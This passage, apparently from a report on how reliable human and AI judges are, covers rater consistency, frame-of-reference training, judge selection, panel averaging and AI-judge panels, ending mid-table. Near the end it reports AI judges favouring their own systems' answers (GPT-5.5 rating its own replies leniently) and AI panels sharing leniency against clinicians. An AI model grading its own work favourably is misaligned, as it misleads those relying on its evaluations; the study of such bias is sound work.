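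But a lasting difference between experts isn't necessarily legitimate, as with the wine judge who always rewards oak. The test also favoured the personalised judge, because success meant matching one expert. The study did not test whether the average of several experts would be a better guide to which products deserve investment.

Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tested experts' consistency by asking them to score some proposals again about three months later. 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. A one-point change is substantial on scales with only four or five levels.

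This evidence of inconsistency within individual experts may be weaker than it looks, because the study doesn't report how many items they re-scored. The percentages fit any multiple of eight, so there may have been only eight items, with three scores unchanged, three higher and two lower. In that case, the true share of unchanged scores could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 76%. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts' standards may change with experience, but scores moved in both directions, which looks more like ordinary inconsistency than a general shift towards harsher or kinder scoring.

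Firmer evidence of such inconsistency comes from medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. For samples with atypia, a borderline abnormality, the pathologists repeated their first diagnosis only 53% of the time. Similar inconsistency could explain some of the physicians' disagreement in HealthBench.

### Can experts write their standards down?

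Nine of the experts also answered a questionnaire about their backgrounds and how they assigned scores, and explained their scores for several examples. Lin and colleagues used these answers to adapt a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to each expert, and compared versions that had different information about the expert.

Given background information and some example scores, the model predicted the exact score 29% of the time on average. Adding the expert's written criteria lowered this average by about three percentage points. Accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts, rose for one and did not change for one. When the explanations of examples were also added, the average was about five points below the original 29%.

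Lin and colleagues infer that experts rely partly on tacit knowledge, which they can't fully put into words. This is plausible, and fits the earlier finding that readers could recognise AI text even when it avoided the clues they had listed. But we would also expect these results if the model was bad at using written criteria. It was small and is now old, and the editing method was designed mainly for changing facts. Several of the drops may also amount to only one to three predictions.

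The model's worst results also point to a problem with the model itself. It predicted innovativeness correctly only 4% of the time, whereas choosing randomly among the five possible scores would have been right 20% of the time. A model that does this badly must be using the wrong part of the scale, so its errors are weak evidence of how hard innovativeness is to describe.

Noise in the experts' scores also limits how accurately any model can predict them. If an expert gives an item the same score again 37.5% of the time, even a model with the exact probability of each score could be right at most about 61% of the time (the square root of 0.375). The limit is uncertain because so few items may have been re-scored, but some of what looks like tacit knowledge could be inconsistency.

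### Which differences should be averaged away?

Much of the psychiatrists' disagreement, but not all of it, came from some of them scoring consistently lower than others. Across all factors, the three scores for a reply were on average 0.52 points from their mean. If the psychiatrists had differed only in their average score on each factor, that distance would have been about 0.32 points. The rest of the disagreement could reflect differing views about particular replies, inconsistency or both.

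An organisation can adjust for a stable gap between experts' scores by comparing each score with that expert's average for the same factor. This works well for ranking replies, as long as the experts rated similar work. It would help little with C's boundary scores, because 92% of them were identical and so barely distinguish better replies from worse ones.

Adjustment is more questionable when the organisation has to decide whether a reply is good enough. If a chatbot's replies needed at least a 3 on boundaries, C would reject more than nine in ten of them. Treating C's 2 as an average score would let most of them through. That may be right, but it means deciding that C's standard is wrong rather than making a statistical correction.

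Averaging has a similar effect. Including C's scores lowered the psychiatrists' average for boundaries from 3.68 to 3.16, but C's scores hardly varied, so they had almost no influence on which replies ranked highest. The averaged score is slightly stricter but still doesn't require the disclaimer C considered essential. On this point, the people who say that averaging erases legitimate standards are right.

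People who defend experts' different standards have a weaker case when one expert changes a score without any new information or change of mind about what matters. That is occasion noise whichever standard is correct, and averaging the expert's repeated judgements would reduce it without erasing anyone's view. Defenders of different standards have as much reason as anyone to want this noise removed, because it makes those standards harder to see.

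Asking people to review their own judgements can help distinguish error from a difference in standards. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, analysed data from four annotators who had judged whether one sentence followed from another and written down their reasons. Two months later, they reviewed all the labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing whose they were. According to the researchers' models, a typical annotator's label differed from the consensus about 18% of the time, but annotators later rejected their own labels only about 7% of the time. They seem to have stood by many labels that a majority vote would have counted as mistakes.

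The company with the legal memo could try the same thing by showing both lawyers the two anonymous verdicts, with their reasons, some weeks after the first review. If the lawyer who approved the memo now agrees that it misreads the termination clause, the approval was a mistake. If both lawyers accept either verdict as reasonable, the memo is probably borderline. If each still defends their own verdict because one wants a clear answer and the other wants every risk listed, more reviews will only show how many lawyers hold each view, without settling the disagreement.

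Someone with the authority to set the standard, such as the company's head of legal, then has to decide what its memos should do. For mental health chatbots, that could be a developer or a regulator. Jafari and colleagues point out that strict boundaries may stop some users from relying too much on a chatbot but drive away others who have nowhere else to turn. Psychiatrists can advise on how likely each outcome is, but averaging their scores does not show which risk is worth taking.

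## Trials of training, scoring guides and judge selection

After the head of legal decides what the company's memos should do, its lawyers still have to apply that standard the same way. The company could train them, give them a scoring guide, select the most consistent ones, or test them regularly while they work.

### Frame-of-reference training

The best-supported kind of training comes from research on how managers rate employees. Early courses warned raters about common errors, such as being too lenient. But a manager who has learned to be less lenient may simply lower every score, which does nothing to separate good employees from bad ones. Frame-of-reference training instead teaches raters a shared idea of what each score means. For the company's lawyers, it might go as follows:

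1. The trainer defines each quality the lawyers will score, such as how well a memo supports its conclusion, and explains the scale.
2. The trainer describes work at different levels. A memo that ignores the contract's notice period might get 2 out of 10 for support, and one that covers it but overlooks a recent case might get 5.
3. Each lawyer scores a practice memo alone. The memo is strong in some ways and weak in others, so lawyers can't get the right scores from a general impression.
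4. The lawyers compare their scores and discuss the differences.
5. The trainer reveals the scores that a group of experts agreed on beforehand and explains the reasons for each one.

All this can take as little as 45 minutes. The last step matters because people who only discuss their scores with each other may agree on the wrong standard. The psychiatrists who graded chatbot replies still agreed poorly after a 90-minute calibration session, but nobody had measured their agreement beforehand, so we can't tell whether the session improved it.

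*Rater training for performance appraisal*, a 1994 meta-analysis by Woehr and Huffcutt, covered four kinds of training. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated it with more than four times as many studies and confirmed that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate. The gain depended on the measure of accuracy, and was among the largest for one based on the correlation between a rater's scores and the experts' scores. Since a correlation ignores how harsh a rater is overall, the training seems to do more than correct general harshness or leniency.

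*CRM Assessment* (Baker, 2002), a review of the research for NASA, also found frame-of-reference training to be the most effective single method. Training people to observe and take notes had a moderate to large effect, but this estimate comes from very few studies. Combining effective methods worked better still, and the best teaching used group discussion with plenty of practice and feedback.

In most of this research, "accurate" means close to the scores that experts agreed on. If the experts share a bias, the training will pass it on.

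### Training flight evaluators

Airline pilots regularly fly test scenarios in a simulator while an evaluator grades them. Under a US Federal Aviation Administration training programme, airlines must teach these evaluators how to grade and must recheck them periodically.

Goldsmith, Johnson and colleagues, in *As Assessment of Instructor/Evaluator's Inter-rater Reliability*, tested how well evaluators graded without special training. They showed 28 evaluators at Delta a 25-minute video of a crew whose engine failed during take-off and who later had to abandon a landing. The evaluators marked whether the crew had performed each of 29 actions. According to the people who wrote the grading form, the crew had performed 23 and missed six.

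On average, the evaluators judged 79.6% of the actions correctly. Someone who ticked every action without watching the video would have been right for 79.3% (23 out of 29), but would have caught none of the missed actions. The evaluators were still much more useful because they caught 68% of the missed actions, though they credited the crew with the other 32%. Their chance-corrected agreement with the right answers was about 0.45, and the correlation between two evaluators averaged 0.38.

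The form probably caused some of these errors. The evaluators were using it for the first time, and some found it confusing. They also normally wrote something down only when a crew fell below standard, which may have made them too ready to tick an action. But their ticks mostly matched their overall grades for each part of the flight, so Goldsmith and colleagues suspected that the evaluators also disagreed about how well the crew had done.

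Evaluators with more flying hours or more months of grading did no better than the others. Goldsmith and colleagues saw this as possibly good news, because it suggests new evaluators could learn quickly. The finding also suggests that an organisation can't get reliable graders just by hiring experienced ones.

Baker proposed a course for such evaluators called "gold standards" training, which adds observation practice to frame-of-reference training. Trainees watch videos of crews and compare their notes on what happened with experts' notes. They then grade at least three videos for each part of the flight, showing excellent, average and poor performance, and learn how and why their grades differ from the experts'. Using the same expert grades in every class should also keep classes from developing different standards. Baker recommended the course to the whole industry, although there was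 only indirect evidence that it would have this effect.

Two trials have since tested similar courses on flight instructors at universities. In Xie's *Assessing and Improving Inter-Rater and Referent-Rater Agreement of Pilot Performance Evaluation*, 29 instructors at Purdue University graded videos of scripted flights before and after a workshop that only some of them attended. Those who attended agreed significantly more with each other and with the reference grades. Practice alone is unlikely to explain this, because the trial had a comparison group. But a statistically significant effect can still be small, and small trials that find an effect tend to exaggerate it.

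Cairns (2021), in *Gold Standards Training and Evaluator Calibration of Pilot School Check Instructors*, trained ten instructors who conduct flight tests at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University. The instructors graded videos on a five-point scale before and after the training, and Cairns compared their grades for 33 tasks. The results looked better without the grades of one instructor, who gave no 5s before the training but 13 afterwards.

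| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the reference grades, all ten instructors | 76.7% | 77.3% |
| Agreement with the reference grades, without one instructor | 76.4% | 80.8% |
| Kappa between pairs of instructors, all ten | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Kappa between pairs of instructors, without one instructor | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Cairns based the main conclusions on the other nine instructors and considered the training somewhat effective. But an organisation that trains ten people can't exclude the one who got worse unless it tests them all afterwards. The study also had no comparison group, so the small improvement among the nine could have come from practice.

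This trial could hardly have shown a large benefit, because the reference grade was 4 for 31 of the 33 tasks. After the training, one instructor gave every task a 4 and so matched 94% of the reference grades, more than anybody else, but had a kappa of zero. The instructors had also received highly standardised training before the trial, which left less room for improvement. Cairns's result is therefore weak evidence against the training, and Xie's is moderate evidence for it.

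There is less evidence from airlines. *Improving Rater Calibration and Performance in Aviation* (Holt, Hansberger and Boehm-Davis, 2002) describes an effort to make evaluators at one airline more reliable, using five measures of agreement and data from two fleets over three years. It was a case study, so other changes at the airline could have affected the results.

### Do scoring guides raise agreement by leaving things out?

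A scoring guide can partly replace training by giving judges definitions and examples of each score. The most direct evidence from AI grading is the earlier study of legal answers, in which experts' agreement about correctness improved by 11% when they scored each point separately. Finer scales may also help. Cairns cites research in which evaluators agreed more when they rated pilots on four or five levels than when they could only pass or fail them.

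Definitions and a little practice don't always make judges agree. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, 80 people judged whether questions to a chatbot called for an opinion or a value judgement. They received written definitions, an example and a practice question, but their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.21. The task was unusually hard, because two automatic filters had disagreed on all 50 questions, and the participants weren't specialists.

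Very detailed definitions can raise agreement while making the categories less meaningful. The same paper retells a story about researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who sorted television programmes by how violent they were. Their rules produced high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

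The Delta study shows how leaving out difficult criteria can raise agreement. For actions that the crew had performed, evaluators were right 83% of the time. Without the three hardest of these actions, the figure rises to 89%. But one of those three was dealing with an engine failure during take-off, which had the form's most serious rating, for failures that could injure or kill someone. Goldsmith and colleagues sensibly proposed rewording the unclear criteria instead of dropping them.

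In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) deliberately left out disputed criteria. They worked with ten blind or partially sighted people in Britain and 17 people from two Indian states. The participants looked at pictures of objects they knew well, such as a guide cane or a traditional racing boat, and explained which pictures were acceptable. The researchers turned these explanations into yes-or-no criteria for each object, and an image had to meet all of them.

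The participants disagreed on a third of the images. Some accepted a guide cane with red reflective tape and others didn't, so the researchers left the tape out of the criteria. The finished criteria matched the majority verdict for over 80% of the images. Johnson and colleagues point out that they had used these same judgements to write the criteria, so the match would probably be lower for new images. They also acknowledge that leaving out disputed features is itself a value judgement. People using the criteria will no longer disagree about red tape, but only because the criteria don't cover it.

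Clear criteria can also be wrong. The researchers had GPT-4o write criteria for pictures of a braille notetaker, an electronic device for blind people, and one requirement was a display "for visual feedback". Any two graders could agree on whether a picture shows a display, but if they followed the criteria, both would reject accurate pictures of notetakers without one.

Johnson and colleagues also had GPT-4o apply the participants' criteria to 50 new images of each object. Its overall verdict matched a human annotator's on 78% to 88% of the images, depending on the object. But the human had rejected most of the images, and for five of the six objects, rejecting every image would have matched the human's verdicts at least as well. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may do better, but testing them on images that nearly all fail would be just as uninformative.

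To check whether its own list leaves out something important, the company can ask lawyers for an overall verdict on each memo before they see the list. If several memos meet every requirement on the list but lawyers still reject them for similar reasons, the list probably needs another item.

### Selecting consistent judges

Another approach is to use only judges who have proved consistent. Hodgson and Cao designed a test that required wine judges to give similar awards to identical wines, and few passed. Whether those few would make better judges depends on how long the test is and whether their consistency lasts.

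Suppose a fifth of judges are steady, giving similar awards to identical glasses for 90% of wines, while the rest do so for 60%. The table compares a four-wine test that allows no failures with a 12-wine test that allows two.

| | Four wines, no failures allowed | Twelve wines, two failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Steady judges who pass | 66% | 89% |
| Other judges who pass | 13% | 8% |
| Share of passing judges who are steady | 56% | 73% |

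Almost half of the judges who pass the short test are not steady, because unsteady judges outnumber steady ones four to one to begin with. The longer test is better, but if each wine appears three times, each judge must taste 36 glasses instead of 12.

A test of judges' consistency, however long, is useful only if consistent judges stay consistent. At the California State Fair, the correlation between judges' consistency in one year and the next was −0.01. Inviting back only the most consistent fifth of judges would have reduced the standard deviation of their repeat scores from 3.6 points to about 2.7 if the true correlation were 0.5, as in the earlier example with lasting differences between judges. With a correlation of zero, the standard deviation would have stayed at 3.6.

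According to *Observations on Wine Judging* (Pucilowski, 2019), the fair once required judges to pass a consistency exam but later dropped it. After eight to ten years of testing, Pucilowski believed that no wine judges, including Pucilowski, are very consistent. If that is true, selecting the best of them won't help much.

Bodington instead looked for the worst judges, using ordinary competition scores for 2,811 wines. The method, multiple correlation, measures how well a combination of other scores predicts each judge's scores. Most judges' scores were clearly related, but the scores of about five of the 54 judges, the roughly 10% already mentioned, looked random.

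A shortage of data is unlikely to explain this. If four judges scored each wine, the average judge scored about 208 wines, enough to detect a correlation as low as 0.2 most of the time. But a judge's scores may also look random because the wines were very similar, or because the judge has unusual but stable tastes, which only a repeat test could reveal.

Removing five judges out of 54 would have a modest effect. If the five scored at random and the other 49 correlated with each other at 0.40, removing the five would raise the average correlation between pairs of judges from 0.33 to 0.40. A competition would gain this only if the same judges scored at random again the following year, and the State Fair results give little reason to expect that.

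Selection may work better in other fields. In the study of handwriting examiners, eight of the 86 made more than half of the definite false acceptances, a split far too uneven to be chance. Some of the eight may have given more definite verdicts of all kinds, so removing them would also lose correct ones. But their mistakes occurred over about ten months, which suggests they weren't just a brief lapse.

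The Delta results can be used to estimate how much testing is needed to identify good graders. Individual evaluators were right on 52% to 97% of the actions, with a standard deviation of 9 points. If they had all been equally skilled, luck would have produced a standard deviation of about 6.6 points, assuming that their errors on different actions were unrelated. Roughly half of the variance between evaluators was therefore luck. A test using four such videos would be reasonable, with a reliability of nearly 0.8 by the Spearman–Brown formula, but choosing people by their results on one video would be little better than guessing for those near the middle.

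### Testing judges while they work

A judge who passes a test may become less reliable later, like the instructor who started giving 5s. An organisation can watch for this by mixing test items into the ordinary work without saying which ones they are. Blind duplicates reveal inconsistency. Items with known answers, such as a memo with a serious legal error deliberately inserted, can also reveal bias.

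These tests need to include enough bad work. The instructor who gave every task a 4 would have repeated every grade on blind duplicates and matched nearly all the reference grades. Only failing or outstanding work would have exposed the problem. The Delta evaluators also did worse on bad work, misjudging about 32% of the actions the crew had missed but only 17% of those it had performed.

Suppose a lawyer normally misses 10% of serious errors but is careless one month and misses 30%. How many test items would the company need to detect the change?

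| Memos with planted errors per month | Misses that trigger a review | Chance of a review in a normal month | Chance of a review in a careless month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 or more | 7% | 62% |
| 30 | 7 or more | 3% | 84% |

With ten planted errors, the company would miss more than a third of the careless months. With 30 it would catch most of them, but each lawyer would spend a lot of time reviewing memos that nobody needs. The company could instead add up results over several months, which requires fewer test memos but would take longer to reveal a problem.

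Lawyers also should not be able to recognise the test memos. Changing names and dates would help, as would leaving a long gap before showing a duplicate. Cairns criticises an earlier trial at Western Michigan University for showing flight instructors identical videos before and after training, because the instructors could have improved by remembering them.

A poor result isn't always the judge's fault. Bodington describes a programme, then under way, to monitor judges whose scores looked random and to track changes in how the competition was run, since these could affect their scores. If a lawyer misses several planted errors, the company should likewise check whether they had twice as many memos as usual to review that week.

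### Evidence for each method

| Method | Field | Measured gain | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame-of-reference training (Roch and colleagues) | Employee ratings | More accurate ratings, by an amount that depends on the measure | Strong, though experts' agreed scores define accuracy |
| Workshop with three kinds of rater training (Xie) | Flight instruction | Significantly higher agreement | Moderate: comparison group, but only 29 people |
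| Gold standards training (Cairns) | Flight tests | Kappa unchanged at 0.20, or from 0.19 to 0.24 without one instructor | Weak: ten people, no comparison group, little variation in the reference grades |
| Evaluator calibration (Holt and colleagues) | Airline | No comparison with untrained evaluators | Weak: one airline |
| Scoring each point separately (*LeMAJ*) | AI-written legal answers | 11% improvement in agreement about correctness | Moderate for agreement; accuracy not tested |
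| Criteria without disputed features (Johnson and colleagues) | AI-generated images | Same verdict as the majority for over 80% of images; no earlier figure to compare | Weak: tested on the judgements that produced the criteria |
| Consistency test (Hodgson and Cao) | Wine | None measured; few judges passed | Weak: consistency did not last from year to year |
| Finding judges whose scores look random (Bodington) | Wine | None measured; about 10% of judges identified | Moderate for identifying them, weak for the benefit of removing them |

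## Panels: what the statistics predict and what trials found

Training and selection are meant to make each lawyer a better judge. The company could also keep the lawyers it has, ask several to score each memo, and average the scores. If one lawyer scores a memo too high and another too low, their mistakes partly cancel.

### How averaging reduces noise

The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown each published in 1910, predicts how much averaging helps. It follows from a model in which each lawyer's score for a memo combines a view that lawyers in general share with a personal error unrelated to other lawyers' errors. S is the variance of the shared view, and E is the variance of the errors.

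1. Two lawyers' scores resemble each other only because of the shared view, so they correlate at r = S / (S + E).
2. Averaging the scores of k lawyers leaves the shared view unchanged, since every score contains it.
3. The errors partly cancel. The sum of k independent errors has a variance of kE, and dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², which leaves E / k.
4. The averages of two separate panels of k lawyers therefore correlate at R = S / (S + E / k).
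5. Setting S + E to 1 makes S equal to r and E equal to 1 − r, which gives:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

R is the reliability of the panel's average. The table applies the formula to four levels of agreement. The lowest comes from *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), where the scores of 16 experts correlated with each other at 0.158 on average.

| Agreement between two judges (r) | Example | Reliability of three judges | Judges needed for 0.80 | Judges needed for 0.90 |
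|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | The three lawyers' invented memo scores | 0.75 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.34 | Wine judges | 0.61 | 8 | 18 |
| 0.27 | Clinicians rating diabetes advice | 0.53 | 11 | 25 |
| 0.158 | Experts rating management advice | 0.36 | 22 | 48 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few extra judges. With an r of 0.34, a second judge raises reliability from 0.34 to 0.51, but an eighth raises it only from 0.78 to 0.80.

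### Why r must be agreement between experts

Wine judges' scores correlate at 0.50 with their own earlier scores, but at only 0.34 with another judge's. An organiser who put 0.50 into the formula would expect a panel of four judges to have a reliability of 0.80, but the averages of two such panels would correlate at about 0.67.

The gap comes from lasting differences in taste between judges. On these figures, 34% of the variation in a wine judge's scores comes from views that judges share, 16% from the judge's own lasting tastes, and 50% from noise that won't recur. A judge's own tastes raise repeat reliability, but they count as error when predicting what another panel would decide, because its judges will have different tastes.

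A panel can also repeat its own verdicts more closely than another panel would match them. In the study of Sauvignon Blancs by Lawless and colleagues, six judges had an average repeat reliability of 0.53, while their panel's average score had a repeat reliability of 0.90, close to the 0.87 that the formula predicts. With only 14 wines, though, the panel's true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.97. Retesting the same six judges also doesn't show what six others would have said. The better evidence on that point is that the study's three experienced panels agreed well about the wines' quality.

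Even for the same panel, the formula's prediction is too high if the judges' lasting tastes differ, because averaging cancels those tastes along with the noise. In the extreme case, if three judges were each fairly consistent but had no opinions in common, their average would repeat no better than one judge's scores.

This may help explain the mixed results of Gawel and Godden, who combined the scores of three tasters at a time. Combining made the scores more consistent for red wines, but the improvement was less clear for whites. Given the tasters' individual repeat reliabilities, the formula predicts similar gains, from 0.45 to 0.71 for reds and from 0.35 to 0.62 for whites. If the tasters agreed less about white wines, averaging would have cancelled more of each taster's consistent preferences.

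*Practical sensory evaluation in the winery* (Cowey and Travis, 2008) also reports that individual tasters in the same data varied widely in performance, and that combining them in threes greatly reduced this variation. A winery that uses three tasters is therefore less affected if one of them happens to be poor.

The clearest test of the formula used crowd workers rather than experts. In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) collected 13 ratings of how similar the words were in each of 353 pairs, then repeated the exercise. Agreement between the two rounds was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13, close to the 0.946 that the formula predicts. Its predictions were also close to the results when they were based on only two ratings per pair, so a company could run a small trial with two lawyers per memo before deciding how many it needs.

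### Errors that the whole panel shares

Averaging does not reduce a bias that every lawyer on the panel shares. With k judges, the earlier equation for total error becomes:

total error = bias² + noise² / k

Suppose the shared bias is one point and a single lawyer's noise has a standard deviation of two points. The total error, measured as mean squared error, is 5 for one lawyer, 2 for a panel of four and 1.04 for a panel of 100, and no panel can get it below 1.

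A shared bias that affects some memos more than others is harder to notice, because it makes the lawyers agree. Suppose they all overrate memos written in a confident tone. Two lawyers' scores correlate at 0.34, of which 0.24 comes from the memos' quality and 0.10 from their tone. By the formula, a panel of eight has a reliability of 0.80, so its average score could correlate with the memos' true quality at up to 0.89. The actual correlation would be 0.75, and even an unlimited number of lawyers could reach only 0.84.

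### Discussion before or after scoring

Discussion can create shared errors on a panel. According to George Taber's book on the 1976 Paris wine tasting, the judges talked while they scored. Bodington (2025), in *Wine Stars & Bars*, cites this as a possible reason for some of their agreement. His table of correlations for the white wines supports this explanation, because the scores of three of the nine official judges correlated with each other at 0.93, 0.94 and 1.00. The typical correlation between two wine judges is only 0.34.

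*Improving Experts' Wine Quality Judgments* (Ashton, 2012) used the Paris scores to show that averaging the scores of two or more judges would have improved on single judges, as the formula predicts. But if some judges influenced each other, the nine judges supplied fewer than nine independent opinions, so the reliabilities of 0.72 and 0.84 that the formula gives for the average of all nine may be too high.

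The California State Fair's judges instead scored the wines on their own before discussing them with their panel. This requires little more than a form and a few minutes of silence, and it gives the competition a record of each judge's independent opinion, which Hodgson needed to measure their consistency. During the discussion, judges can still point out faults that others missed.

Cowey and Travis similarly advise wineries to have tasters write down their judgements before they talk, and taste at different times or at least facing away from each other. One reason they give is that seniority in the company can influence decisions. This is practical advice rather than a trial result, but conference reviewing gives some evidence of the effects of discussion.

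The correlation between ICLR reviews rose from 0.15 at the start of the 2025 process to 0.33 at the end. Using the final correlation in the formula makes the average of three reviews appear to have a reliability of 0.60, but the initial correlation supports only 0.35. At NeurIPS in 2021, discussion brought the two committees' scores only slightly closer. By the formula, the conference could have achieved the same gain by adding about 5% more reviewers.

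Average scores may understate the value of discussion, because a single fact can settle some questions. Suppose three lawyers give a memo 8 and a fourth gives it 3 after noticing that it misreads the termination clause. The average is 6.75, which would pass in most companies. A short conversation would let the other three check the clause. But if the fourth lawyer is the most junior and defers to the others before anyone checks the contract, the discussion will have removed the only correct verdict.

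*EduPanel* (2026) tested directly for deference, though on teaching videos rather than AI-written work. Twelve experts rated 12 videos, then rated them again with scores from an AI panel in view. The researchers had changed some of those scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that any scores were deliberately false. An expert who moves towards a false score is probably deferring to it. The company could test its lawyers the same way with an invented score attributed to a colleague, as long as it told them afterwards.

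### Mean, median and trimmed mean

After collecting independent scores, the company has to combine them. Suppose five lawyers give a memo 7, 7, 8, 8 and 2. The mean is 6.4 and the median, or middle score, is 7. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest scores gives 7.3.

The median and trimmed mean limit the effect of a single wild score, which the State Fair's judges occasionally gave. The median also did slightly better than the mean in the pooled handwriting estimates. *EduPanel* used a trimmed mean of the 12 experts' blind ratings because the AI system's comments had influenced the paper's main set of correct scores.

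The median and trimmed mean are less precise than the mean when no score is extreme. If errors follow a bell curve, the median of five judges is about as noisy as the mean of 3.5 judges, and the trimmed mean about as noisy as the mean of 4.4. Both also fail when the unusual score is the right one. The lawyer who gave the memo a 2 may be the only one who checked the contract, but the trimmed mean would be the same if that score had been a 6. The company should ask about a score like this before discarding it.

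None of these methods accounts for differences in consistency between judges. In theory, the best average weights each judge by one divided by the variance of their errors. But State Fair judges' consistency in one year did not predict their consistency in the next, so weights based on a year's results would have mostly reflected luck.

### Summed scores and ranks

Adding up scores gives more influence to judges who use more of the scale. Suppose one lawyer gives memo P a 9 and memo Q a 3, while two cautious colleagues each give P a 6 and Q a 7. P wins 21 to 17, although two of the three lawyers preferred Q. If the company converts each lawyer's scores to ranks, Q wins.

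Ranks remove differences in how harshly judges score and how they use the scale, but they also remove information about how strongly judges feel. If the first lawyer gave Q a 3 because it cites a case that doesn't exist, then the better memo had the higher summed score. Ranks also can't show whether any of the memos is good enough, since one of them comes first even if all are terrible.

Bodington argues that sums are a poor guide partly because they hide disagreement, and proposes the Plackett–Luce model as a replacement. It gives each wine a probability of being a judge's first choice. For three wines with probabilities a, b and c, the chance that a judge ranks them in that order is:

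a / (a + b + c) × b / (b + c)

The first fraction is the chance of choosing the first wine from all three, and the second is the chance of choosing the next from the two that remain. A computer then finds the probabilities that make the judges' actual rankings most likely.

Applying the model to the white wines in Paris changes the winner. Chateau Montelena, from California, came first on total score, but its scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, compared with 1.3 for Meursault Charmes, a French wine. The model gives the French wine a 27% chance of being a judge's first choice and the Californian wine 24%.

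With nine judges, a gap of three percentage points is far too small to show which wine was better. Bodington's statistical test shows only that the whole set of preferences was not random. The model also uses only the order of each judge's scores, so it has the same weakness as ranks. Its result is more useful as a warning that the winner depended on how the organisers combined the scores.

### Choosing between two pieces of work

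In comparative judgement, the method GDPval's graders used, experts choose the better of two items instead of scoring each one. This removes level noise but leaves pattern noise and occasion noise, which can be large.

In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five people with graduate degrees and expertise in computing or AI each judged the same ten pairs of AI-written research reports. On average, two judges chose the same report only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

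If all the pairs were equally hard, this would mean that each expert had a 70% chance of choosing the report that most such experts would prefer (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). A majority of five would choose that report 84% of the time, but two separate panels of five would still disagree on about 27% of pairs.

The study's AI judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time and with the majority on eight of the ten pairs. Under the same assumption, a judge who always sided with the wider body of experts would score 70% and about 8.4 out of ten. So the AI judge did about as well as this test allows, although ten pairs are too few to say how it would do on other pairs.

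Asking a judge to choose between two answers does not remove the judge's favouritism. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), medical specialists compared AI systems' answers without knowing which system had written them, and AI judges made the same comparisons. The AI judges generally agreed with the specialists about the best system but not about the order of the others. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its ranking correlated slightly negatively with the specialists' (−0.20). The correlations for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were 0.27 and 0.47.

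Comparisons also take more work. Twenty memos make 190 possible pairs, so organisers usually collect judgements on only some of them and estimate a ranking with a model like Plackett–Luce. And the company can't tell from a ranking alone which memos it can use. To find out, it would have to include a few memos that its head of legal had already judged just good enough, and accept only those that ranked above them.

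### Calling a third judge when two disagree

The company could ask two lawyers for a pass-or-fail verdict and call a third only if they disagree. If the lawyers work independently, this gives the same result as a majority vote of three, because a third vote can't overturn two that match. With the 29% disagreement rate in GDPval, the company would need an average of 2.3 lawyers per memo instead of 3, but the disputed memos would take longer.

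The third lawyer should not know the earlier verdicts, or even that there was a dispute. A lawyer who knows they are settling a dispute may side with the more senior colleague, or look for faults more carefully than usual.

The design fails when the first two lawyers make the same mistake. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 4% of memos, and the third lawyer will never see those memos. If the two share a bias, the percentage will be higher. Cowey and Travis recommend more rigorous testing when two tasters disagree about a possible fault, but warn that people who taste the same wine regularly can stop noticing its faults. Two winemakers from the same cellar might therefore agree that a faulty wine is fine.

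### Panels of AI judges

AI judges are cheap enough to use in large panels, but their errors are far from independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine of them on 1,000 items with known answers. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The errors of any two judges correlated at 0.391 on average, which the study converts into a number of independent votes:

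effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × error correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

This number could never exceed 2.6 (1 / 0.391), however many similar judges the researchers added. Anyone who measured only agreement would take the high correlation as a good sign. The Spearman–Brown formula treats mistakes that judges share as part of their shared view, which raises the panel's apparent reliability. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) applies the formula to five AI judges but treats the result as an upper limit, because models from different companies are not interchangeable.

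Asking the same model several times helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This is a poor test of voting because the model was usually wrong. If the task was a choice between two answers and the errors were independent, majority voting would have lowered its accuracy to about 43% with five votes. The correlations between errors, which were 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for models from another developer, MiniMax, are stronger evidence. Mixing models from different families did not make their errors independent when they all received the same prompt.

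Panels can still cancel a bias that only one judge has. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of users' final messages in 50 health conversations and had four AI systems reply. Four AI judges then decided whether each reply responded properly to the missing information, for example by asking a question. Judging alone, GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own replies too confident, while the other three judges put the figure at 30%. Removing any one judge from the panel of four did not change the systems' ranking.

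Combining the AI judges in a panel did not remove their shared leniency. Two independent clinicians assessed 50 of the replies without knowing the AI judges' verdicts. One approved 52% and the other 70%, while the four AI judges approved between 66% and 84%. The AI judges agreed with each other more (kappa 0.65) than the two clinicians did (kappa 0.47).

Afrasyab compared several ways of combining the AI judges' votes.

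| Rule for approving a reply | Kappa with the stricter clinician | Kappa with the more lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Grok 4.3 alone | 0.55 | 0.45 |
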